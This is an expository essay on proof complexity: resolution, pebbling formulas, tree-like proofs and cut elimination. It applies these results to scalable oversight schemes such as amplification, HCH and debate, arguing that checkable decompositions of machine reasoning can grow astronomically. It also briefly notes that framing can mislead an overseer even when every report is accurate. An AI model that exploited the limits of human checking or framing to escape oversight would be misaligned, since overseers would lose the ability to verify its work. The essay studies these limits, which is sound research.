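# Proof complexity and the cost of making machine reasoning human-checkable

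## What proof complexity measures and what oversight assumes

Proof complexity, a branch of mathematical logic and theoretical computer science, studies how long the shortest proof of a statement is under a fixed set of rules. Many of its theorems compare two sets of rules. Both sets may be perfectly reliable and able to prove exactly the same statements, but a statement with a one-page proof under one may have only proofs too long to write down under the other.

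The comparison is relevant to supervising AI systems, which now produce arguments that hardly anyone can follow as they stand. One family of proposals would have people check such arguments in small steps. But if a short piece of machine reasoning has only astronomically long versions in steps that a person could check, a supervisor could be competent at every step and still never reach the end.

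### Proof systems

The theory mostly concerns propositional logic, whose formulas join true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. The obvious way to prove that a formula is a tautology is to write out its truth table. But the table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, so logicians want shorter proofs.

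*The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) gave the definition of a proof system that the field still uses. A proof system is a function f from strings of symbols to tautologies, and a string w is a proof of A if f(w) = A. The function must be sound (it outputs only tautologies) and complete (every tautology is the output for some string). A computer must also be able to calculate it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input's length. The function maps strings that are not proofs to some fixed tautology, so that it always has an output.

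Under this definition, checking time is measured against the length of the proof itself. Beyersdorff (2026) points out in *Introduction to Proof Complexity* that a truth table therefore counts as a proof, because a computer can check it in time proportionate to its enormous length. Quick checking means only that each page takes little time to check, with no limit on the number of pages.

Resolution is about the simplest proof system that does better than a truth table. Its lines are clauses, which are "or" statements about variables and their negations, and it works by refutation: to prove a formula, one writes its negation as a list of clauses and derives a contradiction. It has one rule. From "B or x" and "C or not x", infer "B or C". The rule is sound because x is either false, in which case B must hold, or true, in which case C must. The contradiction is the empty clause, which offers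 nothing that could be true. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, give a small example, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

1. x ∨ y (given)
2. x ∨ ¬y ∨ z (given)
3. ¬x ∨ z (given)
4. ¬y ∨ ¬z (given)
5. y ∨ ¬z (given)
6. ¬z (from 4 and 5)
7. ¬x (from 3 and 6)
8. x ∨ ¬y (from 2 and 6)
9. x (from 1 and 8)
10. the empty clause (from 7 and 9)

No setting of x, y and z makes all five given clauses true. A reader can confirm line 8 by looking only at lines 2 and 6, which makes it a human-checkable step. A step is human-checkable if a person can judge alone whether it is correct, with the time and knowledge they have.

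The length of a proof is the number of its lines, here ten. Its size is the number of its symbols, here sixteen counting only occurrences of variables. In resolution the two measures stay close because a clause contains each variable at most once. In systems that allow any formula as a line, a proof with few lines can still be huge.

One proof system simulates another if it can match every proof of the other with at most polynomial growth in size. Cook and Reckhow used a stricter notion, p-simulation, which also requires that a computer can translate the proofs in polynomial time. They showed that any two Frege systems (the ordinary textbook calculi for propositional logic) with the same connectives p-simulate each other. Each rule of one calculus has a fixed derivation in the other, so replacing every use of the rule with that derivation increases the number of lines by at most a constant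 factor. The choice between these calculi therefore has little effect on proof length.

Other choices of proof system greatly affect proof length. A separation is a theorem that some statements have short proofs in one system and only much longer ones in another. Beyersdorff's lectures include the standard example that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon to a hole. The size of every resolution refutation of the contrary claim grows exponentially, like 2 to a power proportional to n. Cutting planes, a system whose lines are inequalities between whole-number sums, has refutations of polynomial size. Cutting planes also simulates resolution, so resolution has no comparable advantage over it.

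Such theorems concern the rate of growth over an infinite family of statements, so a small member of the family may still have a proof of manageable length. But exponential growth soon outpaces polynomial growth. At n = 100, a person checking one line a second would need about twelve days for a proof of n³ lines and about 4 × 10²² years for a proof of 2ⁿ lines.

### Short proofs for every truth

Cook and Reckhow asked whether there is a proof system with polynomial-size proofs of every tautology. They showed that there is one exactly when two classes of computational problem, NP and coNP, are equal.

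NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but anyone who has such a group can prove it by listing the names, and a computer can check the list by looking up 44,850 pairs. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. One is "Is it true that no such group exists?", because a list of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate for "yes" that works for networks and groups of any size. Another is "Is this formula a tautology?", because a single setting of the variables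 that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

The Cook-Reckhow theorem is that some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates that a formula is a tautology, so the tautology problem is in NP. A computer can translate any problem in coNP into the tautology problem in polynomial time, so coNP is contained in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the reverse inclusion. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. That program meets the definition of a proof system, even if it doesn't resemble a system of logic.

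Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system has short proofs of every tautology. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) notes that the general conjecture, that every proof system needs proofs of superpolynomial size for some tautologies, is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP and remains unproven. Proving it would also settle whether P equals NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer outright in polynomial time. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a question in P gives another question in P, so if NP and coNP differ, P and NP must differ too.

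Researchers now disagree about how soon that larger problem will be solved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of an algebraic analogue. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), in Computational Complexity, called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Fortnow, writing on December 3, did not expect to see such a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

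If NP and coNP differ, no fixed format of quickly checkable evidence can be short for every truth, whether the checker is a person or a machine. Machine reasoning raises a different question, because it starts from an argument that is already short in some system. Answering that question requires separations between proof systems. Separations between weak systems, such as the one between resolution and cutting planes, hold whether or not NP equals coNP. Progress on stronger systems is slow, as *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems with Bounded* (2026) acknowledges.

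### The assumption behind oversight by decomposition

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a limited supervisor could evaluate and steer a more capable AI system with much less effort than redoing the work. Theoretical work often models the two parties using complexity classes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts that early work assumed the human could solve only problems in P, while the AI could solve problems in PSPACE, which allows any amount of time as long as memory stays polynomial. The AI can show that a formula is satisfiable by giving the human a setting of the variables that satisfies it, but if no such setting exists, the human needs a proof.

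Decomposition is one way of supplying it. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to work something out, and during that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time and 100 copies of its own, and so on down. Ought contrasts supervising the steps of the reasoning in this way with supervising only the final results.

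Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the thought experiment into a training method called iterated amplification. A human breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current AI model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to predict the answer the human and the copies produced together. Copies of the improved model are used in the next round, and if all goes well the end result approximates an exponentially large team of humans. According to the paper, the key assumption is that a human coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The collaboration need not be efficient, because even a slight improvement gives the model something to learn from.

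In experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, models trained with amplification learned almost as fast as models given ordinary training on correct answers. However, a hand-written program decomposed the puzzles, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

One of the five puzzles shows how a decomposition can be correct at every step and still grow too large to check. It gives a permutation of 64 objects, which is a rule that sends each object to its own place among the 64, and asks where the object x ends up after k applications of the rule. The program repeatedly halves the problem, so that applying the rule 2k times becomes applying it k times and then k times again. Each step is trivial to judge, but the full tree contains k separate look-ups. The experiment kept k below 64, but for a k of 100 binary digits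 the tree would need about 10³⁰ of them. A person who knows what a cycle is can give a much shorter argument. Repeated application must return x to its starting place after some number r of applications, where r is at most 64, so it is enough to divide k by r and look up where x stands after the number of applications given by the remainder. This establishes the same fact as the long tree, but only for a checker who may use the idea of a cycle.

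The idealised limit of amplification is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another, without end. A commenter asked how much a finite version could do, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day for each person to think. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of one person's work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly "from no calculus to general relativity", and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted it, since a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

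Ideal debate is the corresponding abstraction for methods in which two AI systems argue before a judge. One debater gives an answer and a list of statements that together imply it. The opponent picks one statement to challenge, and the first debater must break it down the same way. This repeats until the judge can confidently verify the challenged statement. For the honest debater to win, each correct answer must have a tree of explanations in which the judge could verify every statement at the bottom.

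All these proposals rest on some form of the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that every answer worth trusting has an argument whose smallest parts a person can judge. HCH requires more than debate does, because its members must also discover the right way to break up the question, while a capable debater could simply present it. Neither form of the hypothesis limits the size of the tree. Proof complexity bears on this omission if we treat the steps a person can judge as the rules of a proof system, and rewriting a compact machine argument into those steps as an expansion from one system into a more restricted one.

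A proof system is an imperfect match for a human overseer because it is sound by definition and people are not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that framing can shape how an overseer interprets evidence even when every report is accurate. Results about proof length therefore describe an overseer who never errs on a step, and a real overseer should expect to do worse.

### Length, search and understanding

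People who call a proof "hard" may mean that a checkable version is long, hard to find, or hard to understand. These three kinds of difficulty can differ by enormous factors.

A long proof takes a long time to write down, so a lower bound on proof length is also a lower bound on the work of finding a proof. But a short proof can still be hard to find. In Basu and Sabin's example, a finished Sudoku takes seconds to check, while solving it can be painstaking. For mathematics as a whole, the gap between finding and checking depends on whether P = NP. Cook and Reckhow observed that if P = NP, some algorithm could take any proposition of set theory and any number n and determine, in time polynomial in n, whether the proposition has a proof of length n or less. Proof complexity mostly studies finished proofs rather than the search for them. This is one reason its theorems seem at odds with the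 performance of SAT solvers, the programs that decide whether a propositional formula can be true. According to Buss and Nordström, these programs routinely handle practical problems with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, although researchers can construct formulas with a few hundred variables that none of them can solve.

Understanding a proof takes work beyond checking it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, said that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and ran to 17.4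 million lines of Lean. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) predicted that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years.

Length was only part of the problem. William Gasarch reported in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts, and that Fortnow had asked the AI model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Better exposition can evidently make an existing proof easier to understand, which theorems about minimum proof length neither imply nor rule out.

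Oversight by decomposition is designed so that no one has to understand the whole. Ought describes its contributors as people "who don't know the big picture", each of whom has to grasp one small task. The approach still needs a tree of manageable size or, in its debate form, at least a manageable path through one. Amplification also takes search effort, since somebody has to think of the right subquestions.

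Any lower bound on the size of such a tree holds for a particular set of rules. *Proof Complexity Notes* states the field's basic question in those terms: given a true statement A and a proof system S, how long is the shortest proof of A in S? The length of the shortest human-checkable proof is therefore undefined until someone specifies what the human may do. A checker may or may not be able to cite an earlier result, follow a lemma more general than the case in hand, or understand a concept such as a cycle. No one can take in a line of 10,000 symbols at once, and a checker may reject an axiom that would shorten the proof by a thousand pages. Each of these restrictions defines a different proof system, and we have to work out separately for each one whether it lengthens proofs by a constant factor or makes them too long to read.

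## Reusing a result or proving it again each time

The ten-line refutation in the previous section uses line 6, "not z", to derive both line 7 and line 8. If a result had to be proved again each time it was used, the refutation would need a second derivation of "not z" from lines 4 and 5, as Buss and Nordström explain. This would bring it to thirteen lines, counting the new copies of lines 4 and 5.

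We can draw any proof as a graph, with an arrow from each line to the lines it helps derive. In the original refutation, two arrows leave line 6. The longer version is a tree, because no line has more than one arrow leaving it. A tree-like proof can use each derived line as a premise only once, and must derive it again for a second use.

Three extra lines is a small increase, but the increase compounds when repeated results rest on other repeated results. A 41-line proof about an endless row of dominoes shows how. Line 1 is the given fact that if any domino falls, so does the next one. Applying line 1 twice gives line 2, which states that if any domino falls, so does the one two places along. Applying line 2 twice gives line 3, which reaches four places along, and so on up to line 41, which reaches 2⁴⁰ places along. Turning this proof into a tree requires two derivations of line 40, each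 containing two derivations of line 39, and so on back to line 1. If T(k) is the number of lines in the tree for line k, then T(1) = 1 and T(k) = 2T(k − 1) + 1, which gives T(k) = 2ᵏ − 1. The tree for line 41 therefore has 2⁴¹ − 1 lines, or about 2.2 trillion. At one line a second, a person would need 41 seconds to check the graph and about 70,000 years to check the tree.

However, this calculation shows only that one way of unfolding the proof produces a large tree. Some other tree might be short, and here a checker who accepts mathematical induction can get from line 1 to the conclusion in a few steps. To separate tree-like proofs from general ones, we need a statement for which every tree is large, including trees that don't come from unfolding the short graph.

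### Pebbling formulas

The standard separation comes from a one-player game on a network of points joined by arrows, with no loops. The player may put a pebble on a source, which is a point with no incoming arrows, at any time. Any other point can receive a pebble only when every point with an arrow leading to it has one. The player may remove a pebble at any time, and tries to get a pebble onto the target, a point with no outgoing arrows, using as few pebbles at once as possible. Nordström (2013), in *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs*, explains that the game models computer memory. A pebble marks a value the computer is storing, and the computer needs all the inputs to a calculation in memory before it can do the calculation.

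In a small example pyramid, the base consists of the sources u, v and w. Point x rests on u and v, point y rests on v and w, and the target z rests on x and y. The player needs four pebbles, because if y receives its pebble after x, then x, v, w and y must all have pebbles at that moment. The same reasoning applies if x comes second.

We can turn any such network into a contradictory formula with one variable per point. The clauses state that every source is true, that a point is true if its supports are, and that the target is false. The obvious refutation works upward from the sources and may use the same point many times. Beyersdorff notes that these formulas also have short tree-like refutations, which start at the target. In the pyramid, z is false, so x or y is false. Replacing x by its supports gives "u, v or y is false", and replacing y gives "u, v or w is false", which contradicts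 the sources. This refutation uses each derived clause only once. These formulas therefore don't show that tree-like refutations must be much longer than graph-like ones, even though unfolding the upward refutation into a tree can make it much longer.

Giving each point two variables, one for a black pebble and one for a white pebble, removes the shortcut. The new clauses require that every source has a pebble of at least one colour, that a point has a pebble if its supports do, whatever their colours, and that the target has no pebble. For a point with two supports, the second condition takes four clauses, one for each combination of colours. The formula for the small pyramid has 17 clauses and 12 variables.

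The upward refutation still works. It handles each point after its supports and derives "this point has a black or a white pebble". For a point with two supports, the derivation uses the supports' clauses and the four colour clauses and takes six resolution steps. Two more steps at the target produce the contradiction, so the refutation's length grows in proportion to the number of points.

Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 2004 that for suitable networks of n points, with at most two supports per point, every tree-like refutation of the formulas has size at least exp(Ω(n/log n)), meaning exponential in some constant multiple of n/log n. The same formulas have resolution refutations of size proportional to n. Goerdt had found a weaker separation in 1992, and Bonet, Esteban, Galesi and Johannsen found the first exponential one in 1998.

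### Why every tree is large

Beyersdorff presents the proof by first reading a tree-like refutation backwards as a plan for asking questions. The last step combines "p" with "not p" for some variable p. We ask whether p is true and move to whichever of the two clauses the answer makes false. That clause also came from a resolution step, so we ask about the variable in that step, and continue until we reach one of the given clauses, which our answers have made false.

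A game between two players, Prover and Delayer, gives a lower bound on the size of tree-like refutations. Prover asks about variables, and the game ends when the answers make one of the given clauses false. Delayer can answer "true" or "false", or can score a point by letting Prover choose the answer. If a tree-like refutation with S lines exists, Prover can follow it and, when given the choice, pick the answer that leads to the smaller branch. Each point then at least halves what remains of the tree. At least one line remains at the end, so Delayer can score at most log₂ S points. So if Delayer can guarantee p points against any Prover, every tree-like refutation has at least 2ᵖ lines.

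This reasoning fails for graphs. The two branches of a tree have no lines in common, so the smaller branch contains at most half of the lines. In a graph, both branches may lead back to the same lines, so choosing one branch may rule out very few of them.

It remains to find a good strategy for Delayer on the two-colour formulas. Delayer keeps a list of free points, initially the sources, and a list of goals, initially just the target. Delayer also keeps track of the pebble count, which is the fewest pebbles with which a player could reach any goal if free points could receive pebbles at any time. When Prover asks whether a point v has a pebble of a certain colour, Delayer follows these rules:

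1. If v is free, answer yes.
2. If v is a goal, answer no.
3. If v is neither, and making it a goal would leave the pebble count unchanged, make it a goal and answer no.
4. If v is neither, and making it a goal would lower the pebble count, make it free, let Prover choose the answer and score a point.

Under rule 4, Prover gains little from the choice. If Prover decides that v has no black pebble, Delayer will still say that v has a white one.

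The pebble count falls by at most one for each point Delayer scores. Suppose the count is k when rule 4 applies. A player could reach v with fewer than k pebbles, leave one pebble there, clear the rest of the board and continue as if v were free. If continuing took fewer than k − 1 pebbles, the player could reach an old goal with fewer than k in total, which contradicts the definition of k. So the count with v free is at least k − 1.

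The game ends when the answers violate a clause. Delayer's rules prevent violations of the clauses about sources or the target, so the violated clause is about a point and its two supports. The supports are free and the point is a goal, so three pebbles are enough to reach it. If the network originally needed P pebbles, Delayer has scored at least P − 3, and every tree-like refutation has at least 2 to the power P − 3 lines.

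A pyramid with 42 points along its base has 903 points in total and needs 43 pebbles. Every tree-like refutation therefore has at least 2⁴⁰ lines, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many for a person to check. The upward refutation takes 5,168 resolution steps. Pyramids are far from the worst case, because the number of pebbles they need grows only like the square root of the number of points. In 1977, Paul, Tarjan and Celoni constructed networks with n points that need a number of pebbles proportional to n/log n, and these networks give the bound in the theorem.

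### Trees with longer lines

In a Frege system, where a line can be any formula, banning reuse lengthens proofs much less. Krajíček proved that any graph-like Frege proof can be turned into a tree-like one with at most polynomial growth in size. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) gives the argument, which replaces each line of the original proof with the conjunction of all the lines so far. If the original lines are A, B and C, the new ones are "A", "A and B" and "A and B and C". Each conjunction contains everything the next step uses, so no step has to go back further than the line before it.

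A conjunction does not follow from the one before it by a single rule, so the proof needs intermediate steps. If the next original line is an axiom D, the calculus has a short tree-like proof of "if X, then X and D" for any formula X, and applying this to the current conjunction adds D to it. If the next line is instead a formula E inferred by modus ponens from D and "if D then E", both premises are already in the conjunction. The proof moves them to the end, adds E after them and puts them back in their original places. Each of these operations has a tree-like proof of polynomial size, so the whole proof becomes a long chain of conjunctions with small subproofs attached along it.

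Pudlak finds the theorem surprising because computation seems to behave differently. A Boolean circuit can send an intermediate result to several places, while a formula has to write out the calculation again each time. Most researchers believe circuits can be exponentially smaller than formulas for this reason, although nobody has proved it. The theorem shows that Frege systems have no such gap, even though their proofs can also either reuse a result or derive it again each time.

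This method makes the lines longer. If each line of the domino proof has 50 symbols, the last conjunction has about 2,000 and all 41 together have about 43,000, before the filling in. That is still far shorter than 2.2 trillion lines. But for a proof of 10,000 such lines, the last conjunction would have half a million symbols, about as many as a novel. Resolution cannot use this method, because a clause is an "or" statement and cannot express that two other clauses are both true. How much a ban on reuse lengthens a proof thus depends on how much one line may contain, and researchers have proved superpolynomial lower bounds for some kinds of tree whose lines must stay short.

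### A shared record of settled claims

A recursive oversight scheme such as HCH resembles a tree, because each helper starts with a question and doesn't know what the others have established. If a thousand helpers need the same fact, the scheme derives it a thousand times. Giving each helper everything established so far would imitate the Frege construction, but a helper with 15 minutes could not read it all. A more practical remedy is a shared record of settled claims that any helper may cite, which turns the tree back into a graph.

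SAT solvers went through a similar change. The basic backtracking method tries a value for one variable, explores the consequences, and then tries the other value. Buss and Nordström describe an exact correspondence between this method's runs on contradictory formulas and tree-like resolution refutations, so the lower bound for pebbling formulas holds however well the method chooses its variables. Modern solvers also store a new clause whenever they reach a dead end, to avoid similar dead ends later. With ideal choices of variables, frequent restarts and no deletion of stored clauses, such a solver can match the shortest resolution refutation up to polynomial growth. Real solvers delete most of their stored clauses because a large store uses memory and slows down each step.

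Buss, Hoffmann and Johannsen (2008), in *Resolution Trees with Lemmas*, studied what such a record must contain. They found that trees allowed to cite any clause proved earlier in them are as powerful as general resolution, up to polynomial growth in proof size. This holds even if the trees may cite only clauses with very simple derivations, in which every step has at least one premise that is either given or already on the record. A graph with s lines, whose longest chain has d steps, can be converted into such a tree with fewer than 2sd lines. For a graph of 1,000 lines with a longest chain of 50 steps, the tree would need fewer than 100,000 lines. This is encouraging for human checkers because each new entry could rest on a simple chain of reasoning from earlier ones.

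However, the record needs to accept long entries. Buss and colleagues also considered the pigeonhole formulas with n holes, allowing trees to cite only clauses with fewer than n/2 variables. The refutations then have size exponential in n log n, which is asymptotically no better than the bound for trees with no record. Unrestricted resolution has refutations of size exponential in n, which is smaller by a superpolynomial factor. A record of human reasoning could face a similar problem, because a claim often holds only under certain conditions and a safe entry has to state them all. Requiring brief entries might therefore exclude the ones that save the most work.

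This is an analogy, and no theorem about resolution gives a lower bound on human helpers' work. People can state general lemmas and combine several facts in one sentence, so they are closer to a Frege system with a limit on line size than to resolution. The tree also overstates the work in some schemes. Two copies of Hugh in HCH give identical answers to identical questions, so a computer running the scheme could store and reuse each answer, though it might miss a match when helpers worded the same question differently. A debate follows a single path, and unfolding a graph into a tree does not lengthen its paths. In the domino proof, the longest path has 41 lines in either form.

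The analogy is also imprecise because a human record could contain errors. Every line in a resolution refutation follows from the given clauses, so citing one is always safe. A false claim in a human record would affect every argument that cites it, and if people never derived the claim again, they wouldn't get a conflicting answer that might expose the mistake. But a record also leaves far more effort available for checking each entry. If a thousand people independently checked every line of the domino proof, they would make 41,000 checks, compared with 2.2 trillion for a single pass through the tree.

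## Removing lemmas from a proof

The 41-line domino proof is short partly because each line applies to any domino in the row. Suppose a checker accepts only claims about particular dominoes, such as "if domino 7 falls, so does domino 8". To show that domino 0 brings down domino 2⁴⁰, it must check about 1.1 trillion such claims. Saving settled claims for reuse would not help, because all of these claims are different. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) gives the same example in symbols and notes that every proof without lemmas needs all 2ⁿ instances of the premise "if a domino falls, so does the next" to reach domino 2ⁿ.

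This growth is exponential. With more abstract lemmas, the cost of doing without them can be far greater.

### The cut rule

In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen published the sequent calculus, a proof system whose lines are called sequents. The sequent "A, B → C, D" means that if A and B are both true, then at least one of C and D is true. Proofs start from trivial sequents such as "A → A" and use rules to derive new ones. One rule derives "Γ → A and B" from "Γ → A" and "Γ → B", where Γ is any list of assumptions.

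The cut rule lets a proof use a lemma. From "Γ → A" and "A, Γ → B", it infers "Γ → B". The proof establishes A from the assumptions Γ, uses A to reach B, and then drops A, which need not appear anywhere in the conclusion. The only other rule that removes a formula is one that merges two copies of the same formula.

Gentzen proved that a mechanical procedure can turn any proof that uses the cut rule into a cut-free proof of the same conclusion. Mathematicians tend to find this surprising. In *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, Carbone and Semmes recommend telling them "You can make proofs without lemmas" and watching how they react.

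Formulas never disappear in a cut-free proof, so every formula in it survives as part of the conclusion, except that the proof may mention particular objects where the conclusion has a variable. If the conclusion is about dominoes falling, so is every line of the proof. A checker who understands the conclusion therefore already has every concept in the proof, whereas a lemma can introduce concepts the conclusion doesn't use. Automated provers also benefit, because a program that looks for a cut-free proof never has to guess a lemma. Hetzl and colleagues note that computer-generated proofs typically stay within the vocabulary of the theorem for this reason.

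Carbone and Semmes show why removing cuts makes a proof longer. Suppose a proof derives A from Γ, then uses A once to get B and once to get C. To remove the cut, we derive B directly from Γ, building the proof of A into the derivation, and then do the same for C. The proof of A now appears twice. If A is a claim about every x, each copy covers only the particular object needed at that point. The copies may contain cuts of their own, and removing those makes further copies.

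### Exponentials and towers

In propositional logic, removing cuts increases proof size at most exponentially. Read from conclusion to premises, each rule other than cut removes one connective ("and", "or", "not" or "if") and leaves at most two simpler sequents to prove. A tautology with c connectives therefore has a cut-free proof with fewer than 2^(c+1) lines. Exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. The pigeonhole formulas have polynomial-size proofs with cuts, but every cut-free proof is exponentially large.

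The argument about connectives fails in first-order logic, which adds the phrases "for every x" and "there is an x". A proof may have to apply an assumption about every x to many different objects, and the statement to be proved doesn't show how many. *Lower bounds on Herbrand’s theorem* (Statman, 1979) and *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) proved that no stack of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, bounds the size of the lemma-free proof for every original proof of size n.

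Orevkov constructed a sequence of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow only linearly with the formula's position in the sequence. The sixth formula has a proof with cuts of at most 253 sequents, but every resolution refutation of its negation has at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. At one line a second, a person could check the proof with cuts in about four minutes, while checking a resolution refutation would take more than 10¹⁹¹⁹² years.

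Both figures are counts of lines, not symbols. The 253 includes a repeated sequent each time it occurs, and the other figure is the number of clauses in the refutation. The short proof need not have enormous lines to make up for having fewer of them. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (Baaz and Gamsakhurdia, 2026) restates the theorem in terms of size, and the proofs with cuts still grow only polynomially.

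Unlike a cut-free proof, resolution can also derive simple general lemmas, including the doubling lemmas about dominoes, because clauses in first-order logic can contain variables that stand for any object. Orevkov's figure therefore shows that a proof may be impossible to check even for someone who accepts such lemmas.

The formula uses a relation P(x, y, z), which has no fixed meaning but can be read as "x + 2ʸ = z". Under this reading, the assumptions are that 1 can be added to any number and that adding 2ʸ twice is the same as adding 2ʸ⁺¹. The conclusion is that there is a chain of seven numbers, starting 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 to the power of the one before.

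### Climbing the tower

Pudlak and Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, both explain how lemmas let proofs reach such numbers so quickly. Their explanation also works for dominoes numbered from 0. We assume that domino 0 falls, that if any domino falls, so does the next one, and that some ordinary facts about addition and powers of two hold. We want to prove that domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, whose number has 19,729 digits, falls. We do not assume mathematical induction, which is an extra axiom.

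The proof defines a series of properties called levels. A number has level 0 if the domino with that number falls. A number x has level 1 if adding 2ˣ to any number of level 0 gives another number of level 0. In general, x has level k + 1 if adding 2ˣ to any number of level k gives another number of level k. A number can have many levels.

Two lemmas hold at every level k: 0 has level k, and if x has level k, so does x + 1. At level 0 these are the assumptions about dominoes. If they hold at level k, they also hold at level k + 1:

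- Adding 2⁰ to a number means adding 1, which keeps a number of level k at level k. So 0 has level k + 1.
- Suppose x has level k + 1. Adding 2ˣ to a number of level k keeps it at level k, and so does adding 2ˣ again. Adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2 to the power x + 1, so x + 1 has level k + 1.

There is also a way down. If x has level k + 1, then 2ˣ has level k, because 0 has level k and 0 + 2ˣ is 2ˣ. The proof can therefore start with a small number at a high level and finish with a huge number at level 0:

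1. 0 has level 6.
2. 1 has level 5.
3. 2 has level 4.
4. 4 has level 3.
5. 16 has level 2.
6. 65,536 has level 1.
7. 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ has level 0, so that domino falls.

The whole argument has about 20 claims, each of which takes a few lines to justify. Another level would add three claims and increase the final number to 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Written out in full, the definition of level 6 refers to falling dominoes 64 times, and the number of references doubles with each level. Pudlák avoids the doubling with shorter equivalent formulas, which keep the proof's size polynomial.

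A cut-free proof can't mention levels, because the conclusion is only about falling dominoes. It can use the assumption about neighbouring dominoes only in particular cases, such as "if domino 7 falls, so does domino 8". Suppose it omits the case for some domino m before the target. In a row where dominoes 0 to m fall and all the others stay up, every case the proof uses is true but the conclusion is false, so the proof can't be valid. A cut-free proof must therefore include all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cases.

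According to Buss, the same lower bound holds for proofs that use lemmas, as long as the lemmas contain no "for every" or "there is". A checker could therefore record any number of facts about particular dominoes and still have to visit every domino.

### How the growth depends on the lemmas

Most lemmas do not lead to a tower when they are removed. Whether one does depends on how deeply its phrases are nested. The depth of a formula is the number of connectives and quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") along its longest chain of nesting. Each level in the domino proof adds one "for every" and one "if", so level 6 has depth 12.

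If a proof's deepest lemma has depth d and its longest branch has h steps, the best upper bounds Buss reports give a cut-free proof no larger than a stack of d + 1 twos with h on top. For the lower bound, Orevkov's construction gave a tower of height about d/4, and Philipp Gerhardy later reached about d/2. Buss raised the height to within a constant of d, and that constant is 6 in the main theorem. The improvement came from rewriting the level properties so that each new level adds one to the depth instead of two.

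Apart from constants, the two bounds on the tower's height differ by log* d, the number of times one must take the logarithm to base 2 of d before the result is 1 or less. This is at most 5 for every d up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Logicians therefore know the tower's worst-case height almost exactly, although one extra level can turn a five-digit number into one with 19,729 digits.

Other upper bounds depend on how often a lemma alternates between "for every" and "there is". The simple doubling lemmas contain only "for every", and such lemmas shorten proofs at most exponentially. Hetzl and colleagues wrote a program that adds lemmas of this kind to a cut-free proof, and showed that it compresses a suitable sequence of proofs exponentially. They note that any greater compression requires lemmas that alternate.

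The upper bound on growth also limits what proofs with lemmas can do. Pudlak describes sets of assumptions that contradict each other although nobody could ever write down a proof of the contradiction. In the domino example, we assume that domino 0 falls, that each falling domino knocks over the next, and that a domino whose number is a tower of height 2¹⁰⁰ stays up. If a derivation of the contradiction had far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, removing its cuts would give a cut-free derivation too short to cover all the dominoes. A checker who accepted every kind of lemma could therefore spend a lifetime examining these assumptions without finding the contradiction.

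### Checkers who accept only instances

Removing lemmas is the strongest example of how restricting a checker can lengthen a proof, among those that don't depend on an unproved conjecture. The restriction is that the checker accepts concrete instances but no general lemmas. An overseer who distrusts abstraction might impose it by asking an AI system to justify every claim with particular cases. For some arguments of a few pages, the resulting proof would be too long for any computer to store.

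One strange way to avoid the growth is to allow steps that are wrong when judged alone. Baaz and Gamsakhurdia give this example:

1. If Kurt Gödel is Austrian, then Kurt Gödel is Austrian.
2. Hence, if Kurt Gödel is Austrian, everyone is Austrian.
3. Therefore there is a person such that, if that person is Austrian, everyone is.

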